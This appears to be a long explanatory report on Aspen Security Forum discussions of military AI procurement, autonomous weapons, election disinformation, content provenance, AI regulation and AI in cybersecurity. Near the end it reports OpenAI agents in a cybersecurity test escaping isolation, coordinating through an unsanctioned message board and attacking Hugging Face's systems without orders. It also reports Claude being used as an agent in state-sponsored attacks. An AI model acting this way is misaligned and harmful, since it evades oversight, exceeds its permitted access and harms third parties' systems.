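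The Army then moved towards large agreements with single companies. In the summer of 2025 it combined 75 Palantir contracts and subcontracts into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy*, 2025). In March 2026 it announced a similar deal with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion, to replace more than 120 separate purchases (U.S. Army, 2026). The Anduril deal sets prices in advance and gives volume discounts, much as a commercial customer would expect. The Army may spend far less than the maximum on either deal. For two companies that were already successful, these deals solve the problem Murphy Dougherty described, but they do little for a start-up with one good prototype.

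### Beck's diagnosis

When Lubold asked who the villain was, Beck said it was sometimes policy or law but "much more frequently it's culture". He said a contracting officer who tries something unusual takes an immediate personal risk, while the risk of being unprepared for a war seems abstract. He wanted far more training for these officials and more successes for them to copy. Murphy Dougherty added that reformers had spent a decade talking to the people who run weapons programmes and had neglected the people who write the contracts.

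Wormuth's answers partly support Beck. When Lubold asked whether the choice of contract was up to the Army, she said "absolutely", so no law had forced the Army to prefer cost-plus. But she also said Congress needed to let the Army move money more quickly, and Beck's own plan for small drones depended on a change in the law.

Murphy Dougherty had complained that the Pentagon had more than 40 technology incubators and accelerators. Beck said that 267 organisations in the department called themselves innovation offices, and that DIU now brought them together to find overlaps and common obstacles. Having so many offices makes small contracts easier to get, but few of the offices can place a large order.

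DIU had grown quickly, with a budget of nearly $1 billion in 2024, and Beck had an interest in showing results. His best example was a 2020 competition for defences against drones, which DIU ran with Special Operations Command. Anduril won, DIU paid for the first sites, and the command later committed about $1 billion.

His plan for small drones for Army companies, units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers, was meant to close the two-year budget gap:

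| Fiscal year | Main source of money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DIU, tens of millions of dollars | Prototypes and the first drones for units |
| 2025 | Army funds already available, with less from DIU | Further purchases |
| 2026 | The Army's regular budget | Purchases at scale |

Before 2024, DIU could pay only for prototypes. Congress then allowed it to pay for initial fielding too, which made the first step possible. In September 2024 the Army chose two drones for this role, Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100. A photograph with the Army's 2026 announcement shows a soldier preparing a Ghost-X at a training exercise in November 2025, so some had reached ordinary units by then.

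The panel ended by discussing the election. Murphy Dougherty thought a Trump administration might help, partly because JD Vance, whom Trump had chosen as his running mate two days earlier, came from venture capital. Igor Jablokov of Pryon had mentioned earlier that Vance led the company's first big funding round and sat on its board.

### Brose, Karlin and the robot third

In the Aspen Security Forum's *The Future of Military Power* (2024), Chris Brose of Anduril focused more on what the Pentagon was trying to buy than on contracts. He drew two lessons from Ukraine. The first is that a new technology may work for only a few weeks before the enemy adapts, so an army must be able to change its equipment quickly. The second is that wars between strong opponents are long and consume huge numbers of weapons. Ukraine was losing thousands of drones a month and had used up a decade's production of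 Javelin and Stinger missiles in the first months of the war.

He therefore wanted cheap vehicles and weapons that ordinary factory workers, such as autoworkers, could make in large numbers. The hardware would be simple, and the sophistication would come from AI software that engineers could keep updating.

Anduril sells this. Brose praised the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside fighters. Axios noted that week that the Air Force had picked Anduril in April as one of two companies to work on it, which Brose didn't mention. He did say Anduril was raising money for a new approach to manufacturing, and three weeks later the company announced a plan for a very large weapons factory.

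Mara Karlin, who had led work on the Pentagon's 2022 defence strategy, was more comfortable with existing US forces. She wanted to add new systems while keeping the older ones that let the United States operate around the world. She said Ukraine had shown that "the hot weapon of the moment" soon loses its advantage, so training and learning mattered as much as equipment. She also stressed the importance of allies, and noted that China had not fought a war since 1979 and had done badly in that one. Brose did not object to keeping submarines and other large systems. They differed mainly on urgency, since he thought the new systems needed far more money immediately to matter in a war over Taiwan this decade.

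The moderator, Nick Schifrin, asked about a forecast by Mark Milley, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that a third of the US military would be robotic within 10 to 15 years. Brose thought the change could go further. He wanted each person to supervise many systems, whereas today many people operate a few, but he did not expect robots to replace people. Karlin said there was little argument about moving towards uncrewed and autonomous forces. She was more concerned about where humans would be most useful and how few Americans wanted to serve.

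Neither asked what Milley was counting. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, so 650,000 robots would make up a third of the combined total. Ukraine said it built more than two million drones in 2024, so cheap drones could easily meet the forecast by number. The forecast is far more ambitious if Milley meant a third of spending or of fighting power.

Brose's ratio also has a limit that nobody mentioned. If each machine needs a 30-second decision from its supervisor every ten minutes, one person can handle at most 20 machines, and only if the requests never overlap. To supervise 200, that person would have to make fewer decisions about each machine or approve them in batches. Jamming makes this harder because a machine that loses contact must either stop or act without a human decision.

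### Logistics, cloud computing and cheap drones

Other speakers described more routine uses. Wormuth said the Army was using predictive analytics to supply Ukraine. Such software uses records of past consumption and breakdowns to estimate which parts and ammunition a unit will need, and where. She thought it would also help in the Pacific, where distances are enormous. The Army was also investing in robots to do some supply work and free soldiers for other tasks.

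Liz Martin of Amazon Web Services (AWS) shared the stage with her. AWS, which rents out computing power from its data centres, was helping the Defense Logistics Agency move its systems there. Martin said the Pentagon had used AI for years, for example to predict when equipment would need maintenance, and that generative AI could speed up decisions, research and testing. AWS had promised to train two million public-sector workers in generative AI by the end of 2025 and offered trial projects $50 million in credits, which are also a way to win customers.

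Martin argued that commercial cloud services made the military more resilient because they added separate layers of backup. That is true only if the layers do not share a weak point. In October 2025 a fault in AWS's Virginia region disrupted websites and apps around the world. Her fellow panellist Douglas Lute spoke about AI mainly as a tool for disinformation.

The commission reviewing the national defence strategy gave the bluntest criticism of the Pentagon's buying habits. Eric Edelman, its vice-chair, said in Aspen Security Forum's *Commission on the National Defense Strategy Report Readout* (2024) that the bureaucracy is built to buy expensive, irreplaceable equipment, while current wars suggest a need for autonomy, AI, robotics and large numbers of cheaper systems. He welcomed DIU and Replicator, the Pentagon's programme for buying such systems quickly, but called them workarounds for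 a system that needed fixing. Jane Harman, the chair, wanted the Pentagon to shift from building hardware to building software. She also blamed Congress, and admitted she had been "an offender" when representing a district with a large aerospace industry.

General CQ Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not mention AI in Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with General CQ Brown, Jr* (2024), but he said drones and cyber operations had changed the character of war, which was still a contest of political wills. He said Taiwan could therefore defend itself better with a mix of weapons than with expensive ones alone. His interviewer, Jennifer Griffin of Fox News, had raised a similar problem for the US Navy, whose ships were firing million-dollar missiles at Houthi drones that cost thousands. Brown proposed developing cheaper defences faster, including directed-energy weapons such as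 lasers.

### Human control of weapons

The speakers said almost nothing about when a machine should be allowed to kill. On the start-ups panel, Murphy Dougherty called military AI essential "when done responsibly" but did not elaborate. At Brose and Karlin's session, the phrase "killer robots" came up only in passing, when an audience member who worked on AI governance at PwC asked whether electronic warfare was pushing armies back to simpler weapons. Brose's answer covered only the simpler weapons.

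Weapons that use AI are usually grouped by three levels of human supervision. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it selects and attacks targets without human approval or monitoring. TRENDS Research gives Russia's Marker ground robot as an example of a weapon with a human in the loop, since it can navigate and follow targets but needs permission to use lethal force. Brose's supervisors could be in or on the loop, which affects how many machines each can manage.

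American policy did not ban any of the three. A Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023 while Karlin was a senior official there, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, but it does require senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

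The Aspen Security Forum's 2023 programme included *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), a session on whether international limits on weapons were still possible. The Aspen Strategy Group held a separate workshop on AI in 2024, and the resulting essays, announced in the Aspen Institute's *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024), covered uncrewed weapons.

International efforts have since weakened. In September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a non-binding blueprint for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul, according to *Dr Ng* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and both the United States and China declined. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called in 2023 for a binding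 treaty by 2026 to ban lethal weapons that operate without human control, according to *Mitt Regan Autonomous Deadly Weapons*.

### Replicator, DIU and the new AI strategy

In August 2023, Replicator set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it delivered only hundreds. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that some systems had proved unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different manufacturers. Brose's idea of one person supervising many drones requires such software. The programme moved to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

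Beck resigned from DIU in August 2025, a month after the Pentagon's withdrawal from that year's forum kept him from attending. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, then ran the unit until Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs partner, took over in January 2026. In a session at the 2025 forum, Aspen Security Forum's *From Acquisition to Adoption* (2025), Joe Felter of Stanford said DIU was doing well and deserved more money. Brose said in the same session that changing the whole Pentagon had never been DIU's job and that the services had to do it themselves. He thought about 2% of the defence budget would be enough, which is $17 billion a year on the $850 billion budget he had cited in 2024.

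Under Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon has adopted much of what Brose wanted. In July 2025 Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. The Pentagon then planned to buy about 340,000 small attack drones in four rounds through a $1 billion programme, with the price of each falling from about $5,000 to $2,300. Most of these drones need one person to steer each one to a single target, so the programme provides mass production without changing the ratio of operators to drones.

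Generative AI spread faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million military and civilian staff. In an AI strategy signed the next month, Hegseth called for putting new models into use within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to add a clause to AI contracts allowing "any lawful use".

### The dispute with Anthropic

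That clause led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it argued current models were not reliable enough to control. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. It said it had no intention of using AI in either way, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military carried out.

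In early 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure intended for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on American systems. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead and accepted lawful use as the standard. It said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any company that trains and updates a model can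 influence it to some degree, so the same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors.

The appeals ruling leaves the question of how much control humans should keep over weapons largely to the Pentagon's directive, which the department can rewrite, and to any limits Congress sets. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

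## Election interference, AI security and regulation

On the forum's last day, Alex Ward of *Politico* opened the panel on democratic resilience by citing a recent report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. According to the forum's transcript, he said Russia, China and other countries were using AI to sway the American election, including by imitating southern and Midwestern speech.

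He probably meant ODNI's 9 July briefing, the first in a series of public updates. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an official there called AI a "malign influence accelerant" because it helped foreign governments produce convincing fake audio and video faster. Ward's summary was too broad about China. The agencies thought Beijing did not plan to influence the presidential race because it saw little to gain from either party, though they were watching some smaller contests. They had not seen any country try to disrupt the voting itself.

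Some of the foreign activity did not depend on AI. ODNI's *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines* (2024) describes people tied to Iran's government who posed as activists online, encouraged protests over the war in Gaza and gave protesters money.

### Finding the propagandists

Anna Makanju said OpenAI had made its tools as hard as possible to misuse and was looking for people who misused them. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) that it had stopped five campaigns in three months.

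| Operation | Origin | Main uses of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Short political comments for Telegram; fixing code for a Telegram bot |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles |
| Spamouflage | China | Posts in several languages; research on social media; fixing code |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Writing and translating long articles for its website |
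| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli company | Articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and other sites |

None of the five campaigns scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates impact from 1 to 6. A score of 2 means that a campaign posted on several platforms but never reached real communities. Some operators had published the model's refusal messages by mistake. Makanju said the "bad guys" did not yet know how to use the technology, and Ward replied that they would.

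She also said AI had cut some investigations from days to minutes. In May, OpenAI had reported a smaller speedup, from weeks or months to days. OpenAI's findings cover only campaigns that used its models and that it caught, so they would not include an operator running a downloaded model on private computers.

Teresa Hutson said Microsoft was training parties and candidates to recognise deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people. Its staff had attended the Republican convention that week and would attend the Democratic one in August. She thought people online rebutted most election fakes almost immediately, and worried more about fakes used in one-to-one contacts, which the public doesn't see. In a similar case in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call, ordered by an American political consultant, in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not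 to vote in the primary.

### The restrictions OpenAI relaxed

Makanju said OpenAI did not let users generate images of real people and was holding back its voice and video software until it had "absolute confidence in the safety mitigations". OpenAI later estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before election day.

OpenAI began releasing a new voice mode, with preset voices only, eleven days after the panel. Its video generator, Sora, followed in December 2024. In March 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company stopped blocking images of adult public figures, who could opt out. It still blocked photorealistic images of underage public figures and images that broke its rules on matters such as violence and hate.

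OpenAI had paid outside testers to try to make the new system produce all kinds of forbidden images. When it reran their attempts, its full set of safeguards prevented forbidden output about 97% of the time, but also refused 14% of acceptable requests. Willison (2025) reported that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create. The Decoder suggested that there was also a commercial reason, because competitors such as xAI had looser rules.

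Columbia University's Tow Center later asked six AI generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. ChatGPT produced images of about half of them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*. xAI's Grok allowed anything, while the new Sora app was highly restrictive. Sora let users choose who could put their faces in videos, Michigan Public (2025) reported. So OpenAI had dropped its general ban on images of real people but kept tighter control over video.

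### How C2PA signing works

Both companies also recommended content provenance, which attaches a signed record of origin to a file. Makanju called it a "digital passport" and named C2PA, a standard developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI tool writes statements about the file, such as how it was created and whether AI was involved.
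2. It runs the file through a hash function, a formula that turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length. The SHA-256 formula has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and changing one pixel gives a completely different number.
3. It puts the statements and the hash into a record called a manifest and signs this with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It uses a matching public key to check the signature, then looks for a certificate showing whose key it is.

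The certificate must come from an organisation on a list of trusted issuers. C2PA (2025) compares this to the way browsers check websites.

Hutson gave the example of Russians putting a BBC logo on a video. They can copy the logo but not the BBC's private key, so the fake will lack a valid BBC signature. But most genuine videos have no signature either. The camera may not support C2PA, a website may have deleted the record, or someone may have posted a screenshot. A forger can also use an AI tool that doesn't sign its output. C2PA therefore warns against judging a file by the absence of a record. The missing BBC signature is informative only if the BBC signs everything and the platform preserves and displays the signatures.

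A valid signature does not prove that a video is truthful. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) attributed to Russia a staged video in which a woman claimed that Kamala Harris had hit her with a car and driven away. A C2PA camera would have given the video a valid signature, because it was a real recording of someone telling a lie.

Platforms have done a poor job of preserving and displaying the records. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a signed Sora video to eight platforms. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the clip was artificial, in a description that viewers had to open. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that five platforms correctly labelled only 169 of its 516 AI-made posts.

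A second audit in March 2026, reported in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some failures came from incompatible systems. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

At these rates, a missing label is weak evidence that an image is real. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 images on a platform are AI-made, and the platform never mislabels a real one. At Instagram's rate, 86 of the AI images go unlabelled, which leaves 986 images without a label. An unlabelled image then has an 8.7% chance of being AI-made, only slightly below the 10% chance before checking for a label. At LinkedIn's rate the chance is 3.5%, but someone who wants to deceive people can pick a tool that leaves no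 record.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI prepares ChatGPT for the election misinformation wave* reported that in 2026 OpenAI added Google's SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself that is designed to survive screenshots. The watermark addresses the problem of deleted records, but not the problem of images made with tools that add no watermark.

### Was technology the problem?

Condoleezza Rice thought the panel should not overstate the role of technology, which can make a problem worse but is rarely the cause. She said the Soviet Union under Stalin had tried to recruit African Americans in the 1920s and 1930s because they had good reason to be disaffected, and that foreign trolls were now exploiting other divisions. She also regarded some public scepticism as a defence against propaganda.

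Ward cited an unnamed government official's estimate that only 20 to 30% of the people who saw a false story also saw the correction. Rice agreed that the first version tends to stick. She recalled the false story that American personnel had flushed a Koran down a toilet, which spread across the Middle East while officials were still checking it. She wanted to stop lies before they spread, so she gave technology a larger role here than in her first answer.

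Douglas Lute had been more worried the day before. He predicted that disinformation and election interference would be amplified by AI, "maybe even supercharged in scale, scope and pace", according to the forum transcript.

For the 2024 election, the evidence favours Rice. In September ODNI said generative AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. Russia had made the most AI content about the election, including text, images, audio and video. According to KRDO, an official told reporters that foreign operators were behind on the things they needed most: getting round the restrictions in AI tools, building sophisticated models of their own and getting their material to the right audience. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) predicted more activity before the vote, some of it using AI.

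After the election, Meta said AI content had made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, and thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Neither Meta nor the Princeton study measured how many voters changed their minds.

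By the 2026 midterms, Lute's forecast looked more accurate, although most of the visible growth came from American campaigns, which could pay to reach the audience that foreign operators had struggled to reach. Nieman Lab reported in November that these campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Some ads used AI in place of stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

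Foreign activity in 2026 is harder to judge, partly because ODNI announced in August 2025 that it was winding down the centre that had coordinated its election updates. Bernard (2026) warned in *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that autonomous agents could make deceptive campaigns far cheaper to run. The agents could also hold thousands of the private conversations that worried Hutson.

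OpenAI still prohibited deceptive campaigning. It also refused political advertising and endorsed a federal bill against deceptive AI media about candidates, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. By October, ChatGPT was providing voting information compiled with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

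### Rice's argument for winning the race

When Ward suggested that the American lead over China was good news, Rice called it "absolutely critical". Her argument has five steps:

1. AI has dangers as well as benefits.
2. In a democracy, investigative reporters, congressional hearings and whistleblowers expose such dangers.
3. None of this will happen in Beijing.
4. It is therefore safer for a democracy to win the race.
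5. China will not slow itself down with regulation, so the United States should avoid rules that slow its own progress.

She asked the audience to imagine that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union had built nuclear weapons first.

Recent events at OpenAI supported the second step. In May 2024, journalists revealed that the company had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped the practice. But in June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that whistleblower laws gave them too little protection, because those laws mainly cover illegal acts and many of AI's risks were not yet regulated. On that view, exposing AI's dangers depends partly on the kind of rules Rice wanted to delay. Rules also matter once a danger is public, because a hearing achieves little if nobody can require a company to change.

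China does suppress this kind of scrutiny, as Rice said. Police in Wuhan, for example, reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what became the Covid-19 pandemic. But China also regulates AI, contrary to what Rice suggested. It has required security assessments for many public chatbots since August 2023 and labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Much of this regulation serves censorship, but it still burdens developers. Rice herself argued that the party's ideological demands would slow them.

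The fourth step depends on the winner keeping its lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only four years after the United States did, and American AI developers lead by months. Most people who share Rice's values would still want that lead.

A more serious objection is that racing itself can make AI less safe. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and its rival chooses a safety level of 0, the leader can choose almost 0.3 and still win, but the chance of disaster is about 70%. With a lead of 0.8, it could reduce that chance to about 20%.

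The model partly supports Rice, because a large lead gives the leader room to be careful. But it also implies that a leader with only a small lead will cut safety to keep it. OpenAI similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Rice's argument is therefore a better case for chip controls, which slow the rival, than for avoiding safety rules at home.

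She also did not want companies to steer the technology alone. She said that no university or group of universities had Microsoft's computing power, and suggested partnerships or a role for the national laboratories. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to use its laboratories to build an AI platform for science, an effort called the Genesis Mission.

### Washington and the states

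Ward asked about the Republican platform, which promised lighter regulation. Hutson answered that Microsoft had asked for federal rules and did not want 50 different state regimes, which would make business "impossible". She thought everyone could at least agree to ban fake pornography of teenage girls. Congress later passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalized publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

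Rice warned that regulators would regulate "even if they don't understand what they're regulating", and wanted to educate officials first. Makanju's answer was the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the Commerce Department's standards agency in 2023. She said much of the debate was based on "vibes", because people had no agreed definition of a catastrophic risk or way to measure one, and that the institute could supply the science.

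In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart examined models from both companies. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, and the institute's director left in February 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with less emphasis on safety and more on competition, and gave it the added job of resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Makanju's measuring body continued to test models under its new name, and in September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's were less capable than leading American ones and easier for attackers to hijack.

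Without a general federal law, states passed their own AI laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a demanding safety bill in September 2024, after OpenAI had argued that such rules should be federal. A year later he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, so in this case regulation strengthened one of the democratic checks that Rice valued. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

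State rules on election deepfakes have been less durable. In 2024, Newsom announced a California law against knowingly distributing deceptive AI election ads, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 on free-speech grounds.

Congress twice declined to override state AI laws in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, and in December lawmakers left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The patchwork of state laws that Hutson feared now exists, although it has not made business impossible.

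### AI in cyber attack and defence

An earlier panel discussed whether AI would help hackers more than their targets. Kent Walker of Google said a defender has to be right every time, while an attacker has to be right only once. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its owner has a 99% chance of fixing each. The chance of fixing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so an attacker probably still has a way in. If AI raises the success rate for each flaw to 99.9%, the chance of fixing them all rises to 90%. Walker hoped for this kind of improvement because AI was already helping Google find and patch flaws.

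He also promoted the Coalition for Secure AI, which Google and other companies had announced at the forum the day before. According to the Aspen Security Forum transcript, its members would share good security practices and work on the software supply chain, because a company is only as secure as its weakest supplier. All four companies with speakers at that morning's AI Security Breakfast were founding members. The coalition publishes guidance but cannot enforce it.

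Jeremy Fleming, the former head of GCHQ, judged that the advantage was "still on defense rather than offense". He thought this might change with the next generation of tools, once AI agents could carry out tasks by themselves. He worried most about whether institutions could keep up.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model as an agent to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. In April 2026, the company gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's review in June found a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in its ability to find them.

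The following month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fleming had worried about what agents would do for attackers, but nobody had ordered this attack. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

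AI has also helped defenders. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, so defenders no longer have to find each one. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4. But only organisations that install the improved software benefit, and Jon Huntsman, a former governor of Utah, had told the panel that many local governments could not afford the expertise to protect themselves.
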